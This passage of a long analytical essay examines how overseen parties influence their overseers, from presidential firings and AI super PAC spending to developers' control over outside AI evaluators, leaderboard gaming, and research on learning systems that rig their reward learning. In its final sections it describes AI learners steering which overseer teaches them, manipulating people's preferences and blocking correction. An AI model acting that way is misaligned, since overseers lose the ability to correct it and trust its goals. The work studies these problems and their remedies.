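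Roberts's argument is stronger for the FTC than for inspectors general. The FTC oversees companies, so a President who removes a commissioner is not usually removing his own overseer. The danger is indirect, since a company that wants a commissioner gone now need only persuade the President. An inspector general, however, investigates the President's administration, and voters can't easily hold a President responsible for misconduct that nobody uncovers.

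Fixed terms and protection from dismissal had probably discouraged presidents from trying to remove officials, but they did little to protect those officials once a President tried. A trial court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement and an appeals court let the order stand, but the Supreme Court suspended it while the case went on. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the Court had already issued emergency orders letting the President remove members of three other agencies. Even in 1935, the protected official, William Humphrey, did not get his job back. He had died, and his executor was suing for unpaid salary.

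The President said there was cause to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, but the courts let her stay in office during the case. On the same day as the Slaughter decision, the Supreme Court ruled in her favour on the narrow ground that the administration had not let her argue her case, as the National Constitution Center explains. Cook's protection worked because courts applied it before she lost her post, whereas the inspectors general had already lost their offices, computers and staff when they reached a judge.

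Lower-level staff also remain protected from dismissal, for now. In October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's argument that civil service law usurps the President's power (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). Career staff may therefore be harder to dismiss than the officials who direct them.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

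Companies that can't choose their regulator can try to influence who is elected to write its rules. In the US congressional elections of 2026, most of the AI industry's visible money went through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts their spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker and counts $72.3 million up to 6 November, of which groups favouring light regulation spent $27.9 million and groups favouring stronger rules for AI or data centres spent $44.4 million, about 61%.

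Leading the Future, the largest political network on its side of the AI regulation debate, wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were among its other biggest donors. Anthropic is a significant backer of Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Overseen parties therefore funded both sides. A developer may support regulation out of conviction, but it also gains if the rules resemble what it already does or cost its rivals more.

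The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and did not share Leading the Future's views.

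Among competitive races in November, the industry spent the most on the South Carolina Senate seat. Two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Gage reports that the eleven candidates opposed by two pro-regulation groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, all lost.

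Win rates like these are easy to misread, because money given to a certain winner can't have changed the result, though it may earn the donor a hearing later. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main network backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 that were competitive. AI groups also favoured safe seats. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

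It is also unclear whether the pro-regulation money decided the races its side won. Democrats took control of Congress in a year when many voters were angry about data centres, and 40 of 41 local ballot measures went against the industry. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the Center for AI Safety, which works to reduce risks from AI, and even they consider the effect of AI on the congressional results unclear.

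A winner's position on AI is even harder to trace to the spending. Both networks had reason to pick candidates who already agreed with them, so agreement afterwards is weak evidence that the money influenced them. Better evidence would be a candidate who changed position once the money arrived, or who dropped a bill after seeing what happened to Bores. White attributes much of the crypto industry's power in Congress to fear of being targeted, and the attack on Bores could have a similar effect on other legislators. But Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so its members have not yet cast any votes to compare with the spending.

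## AI developers that select their outside evaluators

AI developers test their own models before releasing them, and leading developers also invite outside organisations to test them. These evaluators check for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for signs that a model might deceive people or resist control. The developer is the overseen party, the evaluator is the overseer, and the principal is the public, including the customers and governments that rely on the results. Developers choose their evaluators much as companies choose auditors, but there are far fewer rules about who can be an evaluator and what evaluators may publish.

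### How an outside evaluation comes about

An evaluation usually starts when the developer invites an evaluator, often a few weeks before releasing a model. The two sides sign an agreement on confidentiality, the questions the evaluator will study and what it may publish. The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model, and sometimes to internal documents or a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. The evaluator runs its tests and sends a draft to the developer, which checks it for confidential information. The results may appear in a report by the evaluator, in the document the developer publishes with the model, or in both.

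The developer can influence nearly every step of an outside evaluation, including whether it happens. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems, is one of the most experienced evaluators. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which are partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and test without asking. METR also sometimes tests a model after its release without the developer's involvement, but by then the public is already using it.

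Developers also control how much time evaluators get. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with new models, compared with months for GPT-4. An evaluator with a few days may miss a problem it would have found in a month, and readers of its evaluation can't easily tell whether that happened.

Developers' power to edit or block a report has varied by agreement. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this and added that none of its other published reports had needed such approval.

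Some evaluators charge for their work. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepts large amounts of free use of the developers' models. Its funding comes mainly from donations, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

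Evaluators who work inside a developer's offices can see much more than those who only query a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Sizov (2026), reporting for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, wrote that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, though a bank can't choose its examiners or tell them to leave.

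### Future access as a form of payment

Even under a rule against payment, an evaluator depends on the developer for its next invitation. The earlier calculation about an auditor who fears losing a client applies here if R is what a year's access is worth to the evaluator, instead of a year's profit. Access lets an evaluator do its research, recruit staff who want to work with unreleased models, and show donors that its work matters.

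An evaluator that cares only about safety may value access even more than one that wants money. It could reason that a slightly softer report this year will preserve its access next year, when the models will be more dangerous and its presence will matter more. Conscience can therefore give an evaluator a reason to be lenient, whereas it gives an auditor a reason to resist leniency.

Because there are few frontier developers, each one matters more to an evaluator. Arthur Andersen had difficulty standing up to Enron even though Enron provided less than 1% of its revenue. METR names five developers with which it has piloted risk assessments, so a falling-out with one could end its access to a fifth of them.

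Direct evidence that developers use access in this way is scarce, because there is usually no record when a developer doesn't invite an evaluator. Stock analysts are in a similar position, since they need access to the executives of the companies they rate. William Mayew found in 2008 that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to get to ask a question on a company's earnings call. Analysts who like a company may try harder to ask, but Mayew also found that analysts' chances fell after they downgraded the company.

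A well-known evaluator has some protection. If a developer dropped METR right after a critical report, journalists and investors would notice, and the developer would lose the credibility it had invited METR to provide. A small firm hoping for its first contract has much less power. But even a well-known evaluator must rely on what the developer chooses to show it. After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR wrote that it had to assume many of the company's answers were given in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

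### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

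- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and in use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

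The structure closely resembles the one for auditing company accounts, but the accord has no equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect the auditors, and it creates no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, so they may end up writing the criteria their overseers apply.

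The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team and announce a process for putting its technical controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

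Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies are also to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so a company and its auditor may have to agree on the scope of the audit before either knows what the controls must achieve. That gives the company more room to seek an auditor who plans a modest audit.

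In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord also does not define a qualified auditor, set a test of independence or include rules on conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm to audit controls that the firm helped design, or agree on a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial ties, and independent review of their work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that rules would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones.

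Both auditors work in an industry that would gain from mandatory standards, and strict qualifications could keep out competitors such as small research groups. Their argument about undercutting is still sound. If customers and investors can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, a firm that spends months on the work will struggle to compete with one that spends a week.

### Audit laws and bills

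Illinois went further than the accord with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other American state had required this. Under the law, a developer can't avoid audits or drop them after a bad result, but it must also buy an audit even if it doesn't want a thorough one. American companies have long been required to have their accounts audited, and some still shopped for a lenient opinion. How well such a law works will depend heavily on who picks the auditor and whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

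Developers can sign a code of practice to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The code commits them to independent external evaluation of the riskiest models, but the developer finds the evaluators itself. It can go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified.

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. A licence gives an overseer someone to fear besides the client. An audit firm that signs off false accounts can lose its PCAOB registration, but an unlicensed evaluator mainly risks its reputation, and a reputation for leniency may attract customers.

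Few people understand frontier models well enough to test them, and a slow or badly designed licensing process for evaluators could exclude some of the best. Without licensing, however, developers have a larger and more varied pool of evaluators, so they can more easily find a lenient one.

### Control over what evaluators publish

A developer that can't find a lenient evaluator may still be able to soften the evaluator's report. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had been seeking significant control over publication.

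The companies said they were concerned that an evaluator working inside one developer could take trade secrets to a rival. The parties discussed having employees observe the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Either measure could weaken oversight, because staff may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and an evaluator that can work for only one developer at a time has more to lose by offending it.

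Evaluators can also protect secrets by separating their staff by project. At METR, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). These precautions reduce accidental leaks, but a developer still has to trust the people who see the model.

Confidentiality is hardest to reconcile with oversight when evaluators need the secret information as evidence. For instance, how fast a company's research is speeding up bears directly on how soon its models could become dangerous, but competitors would also want to know it. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

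Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports and said that evaluators could disclose any large cuts it made. Reuters saw one contract, already used by some developers, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

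Anthropic has a reasonable case for checking the work of new evaluators, who may misread a test result. But new firms are also the least able to resist pressure from the company, because they have the least reputation to rely on and the most to gain from a second contract. If Anthropic can withhold its approval from them, it has more control over them than over established evaluators.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

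METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of publication control. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and in return could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted information.

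Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents.

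The published conclusions were not especially lenient. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set.

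METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private reports. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration of its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two", a correction that an outsider with only the public report could not have made.

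METR was still able to criticise Anthropic, but the redactions prevented readers from checking METR's reasoning. That is a loss because METR considered much of the hidden evidence open to more than one interpretation, and readers have to trust that it weighed that evidence well. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible on safety as well as commercial grounds, since helping rivals move faster could increase the danger, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason.

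The terms Anthropic announced in October for its METR team are narrower. Sizov reports that Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. This right discourages needless redactions if METR is willing to use it against a company whose offices it works in.

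### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR, has published a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. For example, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A common standard could help small evaluators in particular, because a firm that refuses a developer's terms can point to a rule that its competitors also follow.

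Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard is full of loopholes. The checklist has a question about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor, but none about people who left the developer last month, recently finished consulting for it or are waiting for a job offer from it. Scientific journals usually ask about recent ties as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts those from the previous 48 months.

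Bak-Coleman reports that one person involved in METR's Anthropic assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". Bak-Coleman also reports that another person left OpenAI for METR and was then credited on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The checklist for that report did not mention the earlier job.

The condition on control also wouldn't stop a developer from having an evaluator it controlled assess a rival, though the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the developer owned. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a rival's investment would in any case give an evaluator a reason to be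 harsh. Two American heart associations treat such ties more strictly on their medical guideline panels, where a panellist with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard does little about relatives and friends, donors who own stakes in AI companies, or an evaluator's hope of being invited back. An earlier post in the same series traced forum members' connections to the industry through donors, foundations and former employers. People involved in the project responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which became the subject of the second post.

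None of these examples shows that an evaluator changed a verdict. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so careful readers of the assessment could learn about the talks despite the "No" on the checklist. The general duty to disclose conflicts can cover conflicts that the specific questions miss if the evaluator takes it seriously, but a standard is needed mostly for evaluators who don't.

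Some of the gaps would be easy to close. Evaluators could be asked to disclose whether they had worked at a frontier AI company in the last four years. This would exclude nobody, whereas banning those who had would exclude a lot of expertise, because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies that build them. The hope of a future invitation is harder to deal with. Every evaluator has it, so readers would learn nothing new from its disclosure, and removing it would require changing who issues the invitations.

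*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and colleagues, argues that disclosure isn't enough, because developers can't safely publish everything that bears on safety. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads an institute that promotes AI auditing. The paper calls for audits by independent experts with deep, secure access to private information. It defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. METR's admission about good faith suggests that current practice is far from the highest level.

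Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to the problem of auditors being paid by the companies they audit. Giving auditors greater access doesn't solve that problem and can make it worse, since an auditor with a permanent team inside a developer has more income to lose than one hired for a few weeks. The institute has accepted donations from non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, while METR refuses such donations, so reformers evidently disagree about how much financial distance from developers independence requires.

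### Public leaderboards

Developers also use public leaderboards to show how good their models are. On the best known, Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operator turns the votes into scores, and a 400-point lead means that voters prefer one model to the other by ten to one. Developers don't choose the voters, but until April 2025 they could influence their models' scores considerably.

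In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that the leaderboard's operator let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If each model receives 3,000 votes, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 13 points too high. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, the copies' scores differed by 17 points.

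Private testing also gives a developer data on what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the votes and conversations, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received less than a third. A developer can use such data to train models that do well on the leaderboard without being more useful elsewhere. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these developers, but the leaderboard's operator did not dispute that private testing took place.

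The operator, then called LMArena, replied that private testing was open to every developer and that its policy on it had been public for a year. It also argued that a developer who tests several versions and releases the best is doing what it should, because some versions are better than others. That is true, and the share of a high score that comes from luck will shrink as people vote on the released model. The defence fails if the developer releases something different from what it tested. In April 2025 a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation reached second place. The version that Meta had released ranked about thirtieth when the operator added it, and the operator then tightened its rules.

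The operator's finances have changed more than its method. It began as a university research project, became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million. One of the main investors was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that also invests in model developers and whose founders helped fund Leading the Future. In September 2025 the company began selling evaluations to developers and other businesses. By January 2026 it was worth $1.7 billion, and those sales were running at about $30 million a year.

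The operator now has customers among the companies it ranks, much as rating agencies do. The public votes on who wins each comparison, which limits how much the operator could favor its customers. But the operator decides how often each model appears, how many versions a developer may test in private and when to remove a model from the list. These decisions can affect rankings, and outsiders can check them only if the operator publishes the details.

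A developer can also pay for the test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems written for the research group Epoch AI, and received most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract kept it from revealing this arrangement until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know about the arrangement. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and no evidence has emerged that it did. Epoch admitted it should have pressed for the right to tell its contributors sooner. It withheld the solutions to some problems so that it could check OpenAI's results.

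## When a learning system can steer what it is taught

Unlike a company that looks for a lenient evaluator, an AI system in training can gain influence over its overseers without anyone intending it. This can happen if some of its actions change who teaches it or what they teach. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this problem mathematically for systems that learn a goal while pursuing it.

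The running example is a child who asks a parent for career advice. The child will pursue either banking or medicine but doesn't yet know which. Banking is easier to do well in, so a child who aims to be a banker scores 10 and one who aims to be a doctor scores 1. Either parent will name one career, and the child will adopt it as its goal. If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask.

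### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In the theory, a *history*, h, is the full record of the learner's actions and observations. A *reward function*, R, expresses a goal by giving every history a score. A *learning process*, ρ, uses the history to assign a probability to each candidate goal, written P(R | h, ρ). For the child, the history "asked mother, heard banker" gives the banking goal a probability of 1. The learner acts in an environment, μ, and chooses its actions by a rule called a *policy*, π. It starts with beliefs, ξ, about which environment it is in, including, for the child, what each parent would say.

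A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right goal is a fact about the environment, which the learner can discover but not alter. In symbols, there must be a rule η that links goals to environments so that, for every goal and every history,

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ).

The right-hand side describes ordinary learning from evidence. The learner works out how likely each environment is, given what it has seen, and uses those probabilities to work out how likely each goal is.

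A weaker condition concerns only averages. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point. If the learner can change this average by acting differently, the process is *riggable*.

Which of these applies depends on what the child believes about its parents. If it is sure they will give the same answer but doesn't know which, asking either one only reveals that answer, and the process is uninfluenceable. If it knows that they will give different answers and which parent will give which, the process is riggable. If it thinks each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because asking either parent leads to each career half the time. The process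 is still influenceable, because when the parents happen to disagree, the child's career depends on which one it asks.

Every uninfluenceable process is therefore unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, one can turn any unriggable process into an uninfluenceable one with the same average goal after every history. However, this construction can require strange goals. If both parents would say "banker", it gives the child the goal of maximizing one and a half times the value of banking minus half the value of medicine.

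An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a system plays chess as white or black, and its goal is to win for its side. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it scores when its opponent wins. The goal "white wins" has a 50% probability either way, so the process is unriggable. But the system still gains by swapping, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

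### The price of choosing an overseer

Suppose one overseer would teach the learner a goal worth 10 to it and another would teach a goal worth 4. If a fair lot assigns the overseer, the learner expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it can choose, it gets 10, so it would give up as much as 3 to choose. The most it would give up is the best goal's value minus the average. With ten overseers, one teaching the goal worth 10 and nine teaching the goal worth 4, the learner expects 4.6 from the lot and would give up as much as 5.4 to choose.

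If choosing between the two overseers takes 2 points off the learner's score, the learner still chooses, because it gets 8 instead of an expected 7. The deduction lowers its score under either goal, from 10 to 8 under one and from 4 to 2 under the other, so the learner gains only because choosing changes which goal is used to score it.

Armstrong and colleagues get the same result by deducting 1 point for asking the mother, whichever goal is right. The child still asks her and scores 9, because its father would give it a goal worth only 1. The child can foresee the loss, so this is not a mistake in its reasoning. A learner in an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is certain under every candidate goal. A learner in a riggable process does not always accept such a loss, since the child would gain nothing by choosing between the goals if both were worth 7. But for every riggable process,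 some relabelling of the candidate goals produces a learner that accepts one. Designers therefore can't rule out the problem by checking that the present goals are equally easy.

The same trade-off arises when a regulator tailors incentives to the agents it regulates. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026), the regulator infers an agent's type from its behaviour. An agent that imitates another type gives up some of what it wants in exchange for a better chance of a more favourable incentive.

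### Learning from what an overseer would have said

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to explain their remedy. If a system is told to pursue the goal that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence that goal. If it is told to pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. But if it is told to pursue the goal the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the system on, it gains nothing by writing one.

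The same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer fixes a default policy, and the learner's goal becomes whatever the overseer would have taught if the learner had followed that policy. The learner can then depart from the policy without changing its goal.

To test the method, Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated robots on a small grid. Money lay one step from the starting square in one direction, and a stethoscope lay one step in the other. Collecting money scored 10 under the banking goal, collecting the stethoscope scored 1 under the medical goal, and each move subtracted 0.1. The father stood one step away and the mother two. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. A learner that asked neither parent gave each goal a probability of one half.

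| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its score by its own count | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
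| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the learner avoided its overseers altogether. It could predict what either parent would say, but as long as it didn't ask, the money still counted for half its value. In the first row, the learner wasted moves asking a question whose answer it could already predict, because only a recorded answer would give it the banking goal with certainty.

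The remedy depends heavily on the default policy. The mother's answer was correct in this experiment only because the designers chose walking to her as the default. If they had chosen walking to the father, he would have been the authority. The method therefore moves the choice of overseer from the learner to the designer. The learner also has to estimate an answer that nobody may ever have given, and the designer has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine.

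A more serious drawback is that the designer must settle most of this in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. But developers often don't discover that they specified a goal badly until they watch a system pursue it.

### Objectives that ignore effects on the overseer

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats the counterfactual method as a special case of a broader one. It calls part of the environment *delicate* if designers struggle to write a suitable reward for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. Examples include a person's political beliefs and the mechanism that supplies a system's reward.

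Ordinary training gives an action credit for everything that follows from it. It maximizes the expected value of U(a, Z(a)), where Z(a) is the delicate part of the environment after action a. A *path-specific objective* replaces this with U(a, Z(d)), where d is a default action. This treats the delicate part as if the learner had taken the default action, so the learner gets credit only for its other effects.

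In one simulation, a robot can take a long path to a melting ice cream for a reward of 1 or a short one for a reward of 10, but a person is blocking the short path. Ordinary training produces a robot that pushes the person into a river. The path-specific objective calculates reward as if the person stays on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the robot does take the short path, because the objective removes its incentive to cause the change but not its ability to respond to it.

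The method also removes the learner's incentive to give up value to choose its overseer. If we treat the overseer's identity as the delicate part and the fair lot as the default, giving up 2 to choose counts as 7 − 2 = 5, while accepting the lot counts as 7, so the learner accepts the lot.

To use the method, the designer needs a causal map that shows which effects pass through the overseer. Experiments alone generally can't measure those effects over more than one step, so the designer also needs a simulation or further assumptions. The delicate part must also be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues found that their simulated recommendation system failed this condition. Their objective slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but the drift continued because the simulation assumed that people grow more interested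 in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

### Preferences that legitimately change

Both remedies require a clear distinction between informing an overseer and changing one, but in real training the distinction isn't clean. When a system points out an error that a rater missed, it changes the rater's verdict, and the principal would want it to. Even the wording of a question can affect the answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compared "Which path do you prefer?" with versions such as "Which path do you prefer to start with?" and found that people's answers moved towards the preference model each version favoured.

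People also change their minds for good reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines which of a person's successive preferences a system should serve. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to want them if a system kept showing them to him. The system loses 100 points for the first theory, judged by Bob's original preferences, and gains 100 for each later one, judged by his new preferences. A system that adds up his reactions as they happen therefore gains by converting him if it has at least three steps.

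Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, but it locks those preferences in. If he already believes the theories when training starts, the system will work to keep him believing them. Such a system can also change people while serving their original wishes. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves this ambition turns him into an unhappy poet and keeps him writing.

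The counterfactual remedy is closest to judging a system by the preferences a person would have had without it. This allows people's preferences to change, but gives the system no credit for improving them, which may be the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues also propose accepting only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system, but doing nothing is often the only behaviour that qualifies. Each of the eight objectives they compare either rewards influence people might not want or is too cautious to be practical.

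Later work has not found a way to avoid this choice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which answers an AI should follow when people's moral preferences shift over time, and concludes that it depends on why they shifted. If people have thought harder about the question, their later answers deserve more weight. If they are still working out what they believe, it may be better to keep asking. But a system, or its designer, can rarely observe the reason for a shift directly.

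*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats influence as unavoidable and proposes limiting it, though someone must still decide how much is too much. One proposed limit is on how much a person would regret the outcome, judged by the preferences they end up with. A system could meet this limit by changing those preferences, so the limit protects people only when combined with limits on manipulation.

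### Goals that accept correction

A system that learns its goal gradually may also gain by preventing further teaching. Suppose its expected score, measured by its present goal, is 10 if that goal stays the same and 4 if an overseer corrects it. Blocking the correction lowers the score by 2, which leaves 8 rather than 4, so the system blocks it.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a way to remove this incentive. The designer lets the learner refuse any correction without penalty and calculates what each action would be worth if the learner refused. The learner then receives that amount whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting. In the example, carrying on normally and accepting the correction earns 10 plus the bonus, while blocking the overseer earns at most 8 plus the bonus. Hudson proves that the change does not reduce performance before anyone requests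 a correction, provided that the original goal did not include its own survival as an end in itself and that other people treat the original and modified systems alike.

This approach allows changes after training begins, which the counterfactual remedy makes difficult, but it assumes that the right people control the channel for corrections. Hudson notes that whoever controls it could make a system serve private interests. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a system can accept correction without bringing a net benefit, and vice versa.

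In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study a system that decides when it will be overseen. At each step the system either acts or asks, while a human decides whether to trust it or check it. The human can intervene only if the system asks. They prove that if the system benefits from acting alone more often, the human is no worse off. The proof requires that the system be penalized for asking and that both players' incentives follow a single shared quantity. The second condition rules out much of the conflict that makes overseer selection dangerous, so the guarantee depends on how well the designer can establish that condition. In their tests, two language models, trained to play the system and the human, learned to ask and check at risky moments, which reduced safety violations.

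### Learners that do not plan over their own training

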